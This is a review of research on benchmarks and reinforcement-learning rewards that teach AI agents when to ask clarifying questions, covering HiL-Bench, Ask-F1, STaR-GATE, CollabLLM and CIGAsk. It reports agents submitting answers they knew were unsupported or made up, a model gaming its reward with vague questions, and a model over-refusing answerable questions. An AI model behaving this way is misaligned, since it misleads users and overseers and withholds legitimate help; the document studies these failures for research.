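- The answer appears nowhere in the files or data.
- It fits the task, so a reasonable engineer might think to ask about it.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whole tasks. They required reference models to fail at least 95% of the time with nobody to ask, and at least one model to solve close to 90% of the tasks when given all the answers. An agent is therefore unlikely to pass by luck, and a low score is unlikely to mean that the tasks are impossible.

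These rules also exclude many of the unknowns an agent meets in ordinary work. The fourth rule excludes common defaults, such as retrying a failed connection three times, because an experienced developer could guess them. Guessing such a default is often better than interrupting someone to ask. HiL-Bench therefore tests whether an agent can find important gaps, but not whether it can proceed without asking about minor ones.

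### Gaps that appear as the work proceeds

In the database tasks, a blocker can be in the question, the data, the column descriptions or the notes on business rules. In the software tasks, it can be in the problem description or the code.

To check that agents have to explore, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and someone to ask, but no access to the database or the notes. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The fall was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the question itself.

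This is good evidence that an agent can't do well by asking all its questions at the start, but weaker evidence that the model failed to notice the gaps. A model that can't see the columns can't name them in a question, and the benchmark doesn't answer vague questions. The model might also have noticed the word "overcrowded" and assumed the database would define it, which would be a sensible reason to look before asking. The test covered only one model and only the database tasks.

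Gulati and colleagues found that some answers lose most of their value early in a task. An agent that has to explore before it knows what to ask can't always avoid that loss by asking sooner, but it can at least explore before it starts building.

### Scoring questions with Ask-F1

The agent asks questions through a tool called ask_human(). An older open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with a register of the task's blockers. If the question targets a listed blocker, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant question".

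The main score for asking combines two rates:

Precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

Recall = blockers resolved / all blockers in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An agent that resolved the same four blockers with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

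If every relevant question resolves a different blocker, the formula simplifies to

Ask-F1 = 2h / (n + k),

where h is the number of blockers resolved, n the number of questions and k the number of blockers. It follows that one more question raises the expected score if its chance of resolving a new blocker is more than half the current score. An agent at 14.5% should ask if that chance is above 7%, while an agent at 80% should ask only if it is above 40%. The implied cost of a question therefore depends on how well the agent has done so far, and not on how busy the user is or how much harm a mistake would do.

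A failed attempt can also score higher than a successful one. An agent that resolves all five blockers with 50 questions scores 18%, while one that asks a single question and resolves one blocker scores 33%. The second agent can't solve the task, because every blocker is critical. If the first agent does solve it, its 49 extra questions are worth asking as long as the burden of each is less than about 2% of the value of the solved task.

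Ask-F1 gives every blocker equal credit, but the answers are useful mainly as a set. An agent that resolves four of five blockers with four questions scores 89% and still fails the task. This is an extreme version of the case in which two colleagues' answers were useful only together. An agent that valued each question separately would assign no value to asking about any of the five.

Relevance is judged against the register, so a question about a risk the annotators hadn't considered would be marked irrelevant, even if a real colleague might welcome it. A question that covers two blockers gets the answer to only one. The Llama model also missed about 9% of the matches that people accepted in a comparison with human labels. Measured precision can therefore understate how sensible an agent's questions are.

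### Results with and without the answers

Trinh and colleagues ran the models in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model read files, edit code and run commands. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks and model | Solved, all answers given | Solved, with a human to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
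| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| Software, GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
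| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

The models solved far fewer tasks when they had to ask for the missing information. But solving a task requires resolving every blocker, so the drop makes the models seem worse at asking than they were. Suppose an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently of the others. It has a 14% chance of resolving all four in one attempt, and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. That is close to the 39% of database tasks that Opus 4.6 solved. An agent that resolves three in five blockers fails most of these tasks, but it is still useful to a person who can check the rest.

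By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 should solve under 1% of the database tasks, but it solved 17%. It probably asked most of its questions on a few tasks, so it resolved every blocker in those and almost none in the others.

All four models solved fewer of the software tasks than the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they fill in missing details with the usual choice, even when it is wrong for the project. Database questions depend more on an organization's own definitions, which makes a missing definition easier to notice.

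### Wrong beliefs, ignored doubts and broad questions

To find out why agents failed, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 classify more than 3,600 records of failed attempts. They describe a different pattern of failure for each model family.

The two GPT models tended to act confidently on wrong beliefs. On database tasks with nobody to ask, false beliefs caused 76% of GPT-5.4's reasoning failures and 88% of GPT-5.3 Codex's, compared with just over 40% for the other two models. In one task, the notes stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions". In another, it had to find badges for mentorship but searched for badges of any kind. Giving the GPT models someone to ask changed their failures very little, because a model that doesn't notice a gap in what it knows has no reason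 to ask.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. The company's announcement of *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports this in 45% of the model's "alignment failures", meaning cases where the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. That figure is less telling than it sounds, because it represents nine of 20 database failures, all from runs in which the model had nobody to ask. When it could ask, the figure was eight of 20, or 40%. GPT-5.3 Codex had a similar rate in those runs, 12 of 34, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 11 of 35. However, Opus 4.6 was the only model that said outright that a task was impossible.

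Gemini's main fault was asking broad questions. On the database tasks, it asked 6.6 questions per task and Opus 4.6 asked 4.5, yet both resolved about 60% of the blockers. On the software tasks, Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task and Gemini asked 2.7, but only about 1.3 of each model's questions were relevant.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that these patterns belong to the models, not the tasks. The swap between Gemini and Claude is evidence against that, at least for broad questions. The GPT pattern held on both kinds of task but didn't carry over to the next model, GPT-5.5, which resolved 55% of the blockers in the software tasks. That was about twice as many as GPT-5.4 resolved, and more than any of the other nine models in the paper's full comparison.

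### Instructions that tell an agent to ask

A model may fail to ask about missing information because it can't recognize the gap, or because the program it runs in discourages questions. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in developer products, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. With the default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 solved 7% of the tasks and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 solved 3%. In SWE-agent, whose instructions tell the model to ask about anything it can't resolve, the same two models had solved 29% and 27% of the full benchmark.

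The researchers then added the ask_human() tool and instructions on when and how to ask. The strongest instructions told the agent that it "MUST ask" and would fail otherwise. With these, Codex's questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7, and the share of tasks it solved rose from 7% to 53%. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and solved 12% of tasks, and its best result with any set of instructions was 15%. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code, which had been its reason for not asking.

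GPT-5.5 could evidently find many of the blockers once it was instructed to look for them. Much of Codex's low default score therefore reflects reluctance to ask questions or restrictions on asking them. Some default settings strongly discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had begun to write code. The result for Claude Code is harder to interpret because the model may have missed the gaps or kept relying on its own inferences.

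These instructions would be risky outside the benchmark. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three critical gaps, so an agent that doesn't ask will always fail. An agent with the same instructions might invent questions when a request is already complete. An agent that isn't allowed to infer anything from existing code would also ask about conventions it could learn by reading a few files.

### Scores in late 2026

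Newer models solve far more of the tasks. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 62.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0%. Most of these scores have a margin of error of about five points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance.

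The April models solved between 75% and 89% of the tasks when they had all the answers, and the best current models solve about as many while having to ask. The large gap that the paper reported in every model no longer fairly describes the strongest ones. They may still have a smaller gap, since they would probably also solve more tasks if they had all the answers at the start.

The improvement since April is hard to measure exactly because some models score higher on the leaderboard than in the paper. Opus 4.6 has 38.3% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 35.3% and 20%, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex have almost the same scores in both. Even compared with the higher figures, the best score has about doubled. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. A high pass rate doesn't show how many questions a model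 asked per task.

Newer versions of a model evidently weren't always better at asking questions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 35.3%, below Opus 4.7 at 41.7%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3%, below GPT-5.5 at 39.7%, though the margins of error overlap.

### Training on a reward for finding blockers

Trinh and colleagues trained this skill directly using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the behavior that earned more reward more likely. They trained one version of Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba, on database tasks and another on software tasks. Each version trained on 120 tasks, and the team kept 30 of each kind for testing.

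Ask-F1 would give the model only one number at the end of a long attempt, which makes it hard to learn which questions were good. The researchers therefore split the reward in two. Each question earns

- +0.3 if it targets a blocker
- −0.1 if it is irrelevant or repeats a question about a blocker the agent has already resolved.

The agent also earns a final reward equal to the share of the task's blockers it found. An agent that resolves all five blockers with five questions gets 5 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.5. The agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gets 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6, which is worse than the 0 it would get for asking nothing.

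The reward still favors asking when a question is unlikely to find a blocker. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 plus 0.25 for coverage, while a miss loses 0.1, so the agent gains on average if its chance of finding one is above about 15%. This threshold ranges from about 14% with three blockers to 17% with five, and it does not depend on how busy the user is. Solving the task earns no reward, so any rise in the pass rate is a side effect of finding the blockers.

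Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the version of the paper on Scale AI's website, give the size of the gains:

| Test tasks | Measure | Before training | Trained on the other kind of task | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Ask-F1 | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Database | Solved | 11% | – | 24% |
| Software | Ask-F1 | 4% | 12% | 21% |
| Software | Solved | 1% | – | 7% |

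After training on database tasks, the 32B model had a higher Ask-F1 on those tasks than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the comparison is rough because the 30 test tasks are a small part of the full set. With so few tasks, the increase in the share of tasks solved amounts to about four more database tasks and two more software tasks. The gains in Ask-F1 are based on more data, since each test set contains over 100 blockers.

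### Whether the model learned a general skill

Training on either database or software tasks also improved the model's questions on the other kind. Trinh and colleagues call this their strongest evidence that the model learned to "detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it" rather than learning rules specific to either kind of task.

Training on software tasks raised the database score by 12 points, compared with 28 points for training on database tasks. Training on database tasks raised the software score by 8 points, compared with 17 for training on software tasks. In both cases, less than half of the improvement carried over, so the rest probably depended on learning about the particular kind of task.

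The part that did carry over has a simpler possible explanation. The two sets of tasks have different subject matter but share almost everything else:

- Every task has between three and five blockers.
- Every blocker meets the same seven criteria.
- The same tool gives the answers and rejects broad questions.

A model could do better on both sets by learning to spot undefined terms and ask one narrow question about each. Precision and recall both rose when the model was trained and tested on the same kind of task, so it did more than ask at random. But learning to phrase questions the tool accepts would also raise precision, and it would raise recall because a vague question about a real blocker gets no answer.

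To detect unresolvable uncertainty, a model also has to recognize when it can resolve an unknown itself or safely ignore it. HiL-Bench has few ways to test this. Every task is missing necessary information, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model asks when it already has everything it needs. It also has no deliberately harmless gaps like the twins in Ask2Decide. The precision score counts questions about harmless details as irrelevant, but it doesn't distinguish them from vague questions, repeated wording that the tool fails to match, or sensible questions that the annotators didn't foresee.

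A fairer test would give the trained model some of the original, complete tasks and some tasks whose missing details don't affect the result or can be found in the files. If the model had learned the general skill, it would ask few questions on these tasks and still find the real blockers in others. If it had learned that every task contains several gaps, it would keep asking. The test should also use a different simulated user, in case the model has learned what the current one will accept.

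## Training on what happens later in the conversation

Trinh and colleagues could reward each question as soon as the model asked it because annotators had listed every blocker. Nobody has such a list for ordinary conversations. Developers usually train assistants on ratings instead. People or other models compare two replies to the same message, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. These ratings can undervalue questions, because a question helps only after the user has answered it, and the rater never sees the rest of the conversation. Several research groups have therefore let the conversation continue, usually with a simulated user, before deciding which reply was better.

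### Why a rater may prefer an answer

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants to know the highest-paid football player. In May 2024, GPT-4 answered with soccer players and Gemini with an American football quarterback, and neither asked which sport the user meant.

Suppose 60% of users mean soccer, and the model always answers correctly once it knows the sport. Answering about soccer right away satisfies 60% of users. Asking which sport they mean leads to the right answer for everyone, but only in the next turn, after they reply. Rating only the first reply therefore leaves out the whole benefit of asking.

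Zhang and colleagues offer this only as a likely cause of the models' behavior, but *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) gives some evidence for it. In UltraFeedback, a set of synthetic preferences used for training, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. This count includes every kind of question, so it doesn't show how replies with clarifying questions were rated.

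The same study trained a small model on these preferences and compared it with human supporters in emotional-support conversations. As training went on, the model's choices about when to clarify matched people's less closely, with a correlation of −0.78. But clarifying questions made up under 1% of its turns throughout, so this trend is based on very few questions. Follow-up questions were more common but fell from 20% to 16% of turns.

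Prompting GPT-3.5 to ask more questions did not fix its timing. It asked follow-up questions in 42% of its turns, up from 11% and well above the human rate of 28%, but the timing of its clarifying questions matched people's no better than chance.

### Ranking questions on a help forum

Researchers were judging questions by their likely answers before large chat models existed. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, built a system to suggest questions about posts on technical help forums. If someone needs help with a setting in the Ubuntu operating system, asking which version they have is probably useful, and asking who made their wifi card is not. The system scores a question q about a post p by

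EVPI(q | p) = Σ P(a | p, q) · U(p + a), summing over possible answers a.

P is the probability of each answer, and U is meant to measure how complete the post would be with that answer added. EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information, but the formula doesn't subtract the value of the post as it stands. This omission doesn't affect the ranking, but it means the score can't show that no question is needed.

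The system learned U from about 77,000 forum posts, each with a question someone had asked and the reply. For each post, the target was 1 for the original question and reply, and 0 for nine question-and-reply pairs taken from similar posts. U therefore measured how well an exchange fitted the post, not whether it helped anyone solve the problem. Some of the original questions were useless, such as "are you seriously asking this question?", but they still had a target of 1.

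Rao and Daumé had two experts choose the best of ten questions for each of 500 posts. The system's first choice matched at least one expert's in 27.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for a similar neural network without the expected-value calculation and 17.5% for a random choice. When the researchers removed the question that somebody had actually asked, the neural networks no longer differed significantly. Much of the advantage may therefore have come from recognizing that question.

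### Keeping questions that lead to the ideal answer

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) judges questions by the final answer instead. It uses three language models. The Questioner, the model being trained, receives a task such as advising someone on a job interview. The Roleplayer answers the Questioner's questions as a person with an invented biography. The Oracle, GPT-4, reads the biography and writes an ideal answer for that person.

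For each task and person, the Questioner holds ten conversations of up to three questions. The method keeps the conversation s that gives the highest value of

log p(g | t, s),

where g is the ideal answer, t is the task, and p is the probability that the original, untrained Questioner assigns to g. The researchers then train the Questioner on the questions from the conversations they kept, and repeat the process.

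After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 72% of tasks. With two other models as the Roleplayer, the best figures were 65% and 62%, so some of the skill depended on the simulated user.

Training on questions alone made the model forget how to answer, so it kept asking questions. Andukuri and colleagues fixed this by also training it on its own final answers. When they trained it on the Oracle's answers instead, the model learned to make up details about the user, because those answers contained facts that the conversation had not revealed.

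This method does not penalize questions, and it randomly sets how many each training conversation contains. The model can learn which questions are better than others, but it never compares asking a question with answering immediately.

The reward can also favor idle questions. One of the invented people is an astrophysicist who likes to sail, and the Oracle's interview advice is to find a relaxing routine, "just as sailing calms you". A question about hobbies could earn credit by making that phrase easier to predict, even though the advice is the same without the phrase. Expected information gain has the same weakness.

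### Preference labels from simulated replies

Zhang and colleagues score a question by whether the user ends up with the right answer. They use Google search queries for which several annotators had looked up answers. Each distinct answer becomes a simulated user who expects it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model drafts six clarifying questions, and a version trained only to answer drafts one direct answer.
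2. Each simulated user replies to each question in a way that fits the answer they expect.
3. Another model answers the original query in light of each reply.
4. A question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. The direct answer's score is the share of users who expected that answer.
5. The reply with the higher score becomes the preferred one. If a question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

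The football example would have one simulated user for each sport. Answering about soccer would score 0.5 and asking which sport the user meant would score 1, so the question would be the preferred reply. The model then trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one.

The table compares methods by F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of expected answers it finds. The test has 1,960 queries, about 60% of them ambiguous.

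| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always ask, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always ask, single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always ask, probability of the expected answer | 27.2 | 35.9 | 31.5 |
| Always ask, correctness of the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Ask or answer, correctness of the later answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

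Labels based on the later answer beat single-reply ratings by 4.4 to 5.6 points. They also beat a score similar to the one in STaR-GATE, though only slightly with Llama 3. All three methods ranked the same kind of candidate questions, so these results are good evidence that later turns help a model choose what to ask. They don't test whether single-reply ratings stop a model from asking, because the models in these comparisons always ask.

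Asking also helped with unambiguous queries, raising Llama 2's F1 from 25.4 to 38.3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that questions can help a model find the right answer even when the request is clear. Their examples suggest another explanation, which is that the simulated user's replies revealed part of the answer. When a user wanted to know the release date of a Percy Jackson film, the model asked whether they meant the 2013 film or the 2022 one. The simulated user had access to the expected answer, August 7, 2013, so it chose 2013, and the model gave the right date. The researchers had removed replies that contained the full answer, but this one gave away the year, which a real user asking for the date may not know.

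### Whether the model learned when to answer

The last row of the table is for models that could choose between asking and answering. Llama 2 chose to ask in about 56% of cases. To test its choices, the researchers compared it with a model that chose at random but asked equally often.

One measure counts a direct answer as a good choice if the query was unambiguous and the answer was correct. On this measure, Llama 2 scored 61.9% and the random chooser 55.4%. Llama 2's choices matched 53.7% of the human labels for whether a query was ambiguous, compared with 52.1% for the random chooser. A model that always asked would have matched about 60% of these labels, because most of the queries were ambiguous.

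Those labels are an imperfect standard, since a model should answer an ambiguous query directly if it couldn't use the reply to a clarifying question. But the F1 score, which does depend on the outcome, was also only slightly better than random (24.3 compared with 23.4). The model learned much more about what to ask than when to ask.

The always-ask version of Llama 2 scored 8.5 F1 points higher while asking 0.44 more questions per query. Going by these figures, asking every time is better unless avoiding one question is worth more than about 19 F1 points. The advantage is probably inflated by replies that give away part of the answer.

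The labels themselves also favor asking. Breaking ties toward the direct answer amounts to a tiny penalty per question, which any gain outweighs. Each distinct answer also counts equally, however few people want it. Suppose 95% of users mean soccer and the penalty for asking is 0.1. Answering at once is worth 0.95 and asking is worth 0.9, so the model should answer. Under the labels, the answer would still score 0.5 and the question 1. DPO also discards the size of the difference, so a question that barely helps gets the same kind of label as one that keeps the conversation from failing.

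### Rewarding several turns at once

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the idea to longer conversations about writing documents, coding and solving math problems. For each possible reply, a simulated user continues the conversation for up to two more turns. The method does this three times and averages the reward:

R = task score − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity.

The task score compares the result with a reference, such as a finished article or a correct solution. The second term penalizes the amount of text in the conversation, and a language model rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

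In one coding example, a user wanted a function to split a text file into words. One reply supplied code that also removed common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other asked about the user's preferences first. A language model that judged the helpfulness of each reply in isolation scored the code higher, while the reward that included future turns was higher for the questions. This is the bias Zhang and colleagues suspected, though it is only one example.

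Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. The trained model had a higher document score (36.8 vs. 35.0), coding success rate (13.0% vs. 11.0%) and math accuracy (16.5% vs. 12.5%). The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is relative, and the absolute gains are about two to four points. The trained model also scored higher for interactivity in the document task (92 vs. 62 out of 100), but training had rewarded interactivity directly.

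The length penalty does little to discourage unnecessary questions. In coding and math, λ is 0.0005, so a 40-token question lowers the reward by 0.02. Under the instructions for rating interactivity, an assistant gets the highest of three grades if it "asks all relevant questions" and the lowest if it asks few. If the three grades are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, moving up one grade adds 0.5, which equals the penalty for 25 such questions. An assistant could therefore increase its reward by asking a question that sounds relevant, even if the answer changes nothing.

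After training on coding, the model asked for some unnecessary clarification when tested on unfamiliar material, in this case questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If one question in ten is ambiguous, the trained model makes about 4 more useful requests per 100 questions and 16 more unnecessary ones. The added useful requests outnumber the added unnecessary ones only if more than about a third of the questions are ambiguous.

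### A writing study with 201 people

Wu and colleagues also had 201 paid participants each write a document with one of three assistants: the original model, the model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original. Participants using the trained model also spent 10.4% less time than those using the original and 15.6% less than those using the prompted model. The prompted model often asked unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it asked "the same questions over and over."

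This is better evidence than a simulated user's approval, because real people found that the trained model saved them time. But the study's setup favored asking questions. Participants had to make notes about their plans beforehand, with instructions not to paste them all in at once and to make an effort to answer the assistant. Every conversation had to last at least eight exchanges, so the study can't show whether questions prolong a task that a person would otherwise finish in two. Some participants complained that even the trained model asked them to repeat themselves.

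### Teaching a model when not to ask

A model learns not to ask needless questions only if training includes requests where asking is pointless and penalizes asking in those cases. *Abstain-R1* (2026) shows the same problem with models that can decline to answer. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became best at refusing unanswerable ones, but it also refused many it could have answered. Adding a penalty restored much of its accuracy, and the stronger of the two penalties tested worked better.

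Limiting the user's patience is another way to discourage less useful questions. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from descriptions of images and trained a model to recover them by asking. The reward was the share of the removed details that the model included in its final description. Some simulated users stopped answering before the model had finished, which gave it a reason to ask its best questions first. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a target image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time than the original model. But every training request lacked at least one detail, so the model never practiced on complete requests.

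Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that STaR-GATE and the method of Zhang and colleagues also treat the assistant's answer as final. Both methods can therefore credit questions with gains that a user's correction would have brought anyway. REVOIR beat both STaR-GATE and Reflection-DPO on the breakfast task.

Credit from later turns also depends on what the model does with the reply. A good question gets no credit if the model then answers badly, and *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) identifies answering after the clarification as the remaining bottleneck in multi-turn question answering. Zhang and colleagues used separate models for asking and answering, and F1 fell by 1.9 to 4.1 points when they merged the two. Withholding credit is reasonable if the model will never use such replies well, but it can teach a model to stop asking questions that would become useful once its answers improved.

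When a whole conversation gets a single reward, a useless question can also share the credit for a useful one. CollabLLM reduces this problem by simulating how the conversation might continue separately for each reply. Some newer methods, such as the one in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), reward each question for what its own answer contributes.

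## Rewarding questions for what their answers change

Four training methods from 2026 differ in how they reward questions. CIGAsk and the Information Gain Reward score a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. CLARITI, a question writer for software tasks, learns to ask for the kinds of fact that most affect whether a repair works. BACE trains a model to choose between asking and answering by rewarding the right answer and subtracting a fixed penalty for each question.

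### Two replies with the same likelihood reward

Suppose a request has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right. The assistant gives whichever answer it thinks is more probable. In one conversation, it starts out 60% confident in A, and the user's reply to a question raises this to 90%. It would have answered A without asking. In another conversation, it starts at 40% and the reply raises this to 60%, so it switches from B to A.

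A likelihood reward is the logarithm of the right answer's probability after the reply, minus the logarithm of its probability before it. Both replies multiply the probability by 1.5, so both earn ln 1.5, or 0.41. A decision reward depends on the answer the assistant gives. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and each question subtracts 0.1. In the first conversation, the assistant would have answered correctly without asking, so the question lowers its total from 1 to 0.9 and is worth −0.1. In the second, the question changes a wrong answer to a right one, which raises the total from −1 to 0.9, so it is worth 1.9.

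One conversation can't show that a question was idle, because the assistant doesn't know the reply when it asks. Suppose the question in the first conversation had another equally likely reply, which would lower the probability of A to 30%. Asking would then raise the chance of a right answer from 60% to 80%, and the decision reward would average 0.3 per question. Now suppose the reply that raises the probability of A to 90% comes one time in five, and the other reply lowers it to 52.5%. The assistant answers A after either reply, so the question is idle and its decision reward averages −0.1.

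The likelihood reward averages 0.21 for the useful question and 0.05 for the idle one. If the assistant's probabilities are accurate, each average is the question's expected information gain (EIG), measured in nats rather than bits, so it can't be negative. Without a penalty for asking, the likelihood reward therefore gives an ideal reasoner no reason to avoid an idle question.

### Likelihood with a bonus for ambiguous requests

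CIGAsk, which Li and colleagues introduced in September 2026 in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trains a model to answer questions about documents. The main dataset, PACIFIC, has about 15,000 training questions on company finances, and 16% of its questions are ambiguous. In one, the user asks for the amount of an operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. The reward for each attempt is

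R = F + 0.3 × (sum of G over the questions asked) + bonus.

F measures the overlap between the words of the final answer and those of the correct one, from 0 to 1. G is the likelihood reward, limited to between −0.5 and 2. A frozen copy of the model calculates it by comparing the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply. The bonus depends on a label that says whether the request is ambiguous:

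- +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request
- −0.3 for answering an ambiguous request without asking
- −0.3 for asking about a clear request
- 0 for answering a clear request without asking.

If p is the chance that a request has the "ambiguous" label, the expected bonus is 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) for asking and −0.3p for answering. On the bonus alone, the model should ask when p is above one third, whatever the stakes. The bonus also doesn't depend on whether the ambiguity affects the answer. If the 2018 and 2019 figures were equal, asking for the year could still earn the bonus.

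The model makes five attempts at each request, and the method reinforces the ones that score above average. The method compares likelihood rewards separately, judging each question against the other questions asked about the same request. The likelihood term therefore mainly teaches the model which question to ask, while F and the bonus teach it whether to ask.

The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B on 1,952 PACIFIC questions. GPT-4o simulated the user, and the trained model could ask up to three questions per request.

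| Version | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, free to ask or answer | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
| Supervised training only | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| Answer and likelihood | 0.736 | 17% | 4% |
| Answer and bonus | 0.744 | 76% | 17% |
| Full CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The bonus accounts for most of the rise in asking, as the structure of the reward would suggest. But the full version also asks on 26% of clear requests, which are much more common than ambiguous ones. If 16% of the test requests are ambiguous, it asks on about 36% of all requests, and three in five of the requests it asks on are clear. Google's Gemma 2 9B, trained with the same method, asked on 81% of ambiguous requests and only 3% of clear ones, with a score of 0.774, so this much over-asking is not inherent in the reward.

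Li and colleagues ran each version with only one random seed, so the smaller differences are unreliable. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the score to about 0.70, below that of the version with no likelihood reward. The likelihood reward made a clearer difference in the 3B model. On requests where it had asked a question, that model scored 0.633 with the reward and close to zero without it, although it asked about as often in both cases.

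### Belief in the user's goal

In June 2026, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, applied a likelihood reward to customer-service agents that use tools. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reads the conversation after each tool call and decides whether to ask the user something. A separate agent does the rest of the work. The small model's reward for a question is

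R = [log P(G | conversation, question, reply) − log P(G | conversation)] / L,

where G is a written statement of everything the user wants and L is its length in tokens. Not asking earns 0.

In one example, a customer wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers for gray leather ones and pay with a gift card. Asking the customer to confirm the exchange produces no new facts and earns −0.05. Asking how they want to pay gets the gift card number and earns 0.65.

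The useless question gets a penalty because its extra text makes the model slightly worse at predicting the goal, not because it takes up the user's time. The reward also depends on how hard the goal's words are to predict. A long card number is almost impossible to guess, so learning it can raise the goal's likelihood a lot. The color might be only one fairly predictable word, so learning it would raise the likelihood less, even though sending the wrong color would also spoil the exchange.

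The researchers trained the small model on 2,676 decision points from 500 retail tasks and tested it on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent and no questions, the success rate averaged 15.4% across the two kinds of task. It fell to 14.9% when the untrained small model asked 4.2 questions per task, and rose to 17.8% when the trained one asked 1.3. Even when the user stated everything at the start, the agent's success rate was only 18%, so questions had little room to help. Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task.

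Some of these differences may be due to chance, because there were so few test tasks. The gain with Qwen3-8B amounts to about two retail tasks and one or two airline tasks. Another difference is hard to explain except by chance. Success fell to 12.8% when Deng and colleagues rewarded only the likelihood after the reply, without subtracting the likelihood before it. The training compares questions asked at the same point in a conversation, where the likelihood beforehand is the same for all of them, so leaving it out should make no difference unless the two versions gave different scores to the choice not to ask.

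In early training runs, the model also learned to exploit the reward by repeatedly asking questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The simulated user would answer with the next part of its goal. The researchers fixed this by training with a stricter simulated user, which replies "No, that's all" to vague questions.

### Which missing facts affect a software repair

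For a coding agent, an obvious decision reward is whether the repaired program passes its tests. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, considered this too expensive for training. Every set of questions would need a full run of the agent, with up to 30 steps, and the result wouldn't show which question had helped. In work published in April, they instead estimated in advance which kinds of information affect success:

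1. They used expert reviewers' notes on 112 unclear GitHub issues to sort missing information into six categories.
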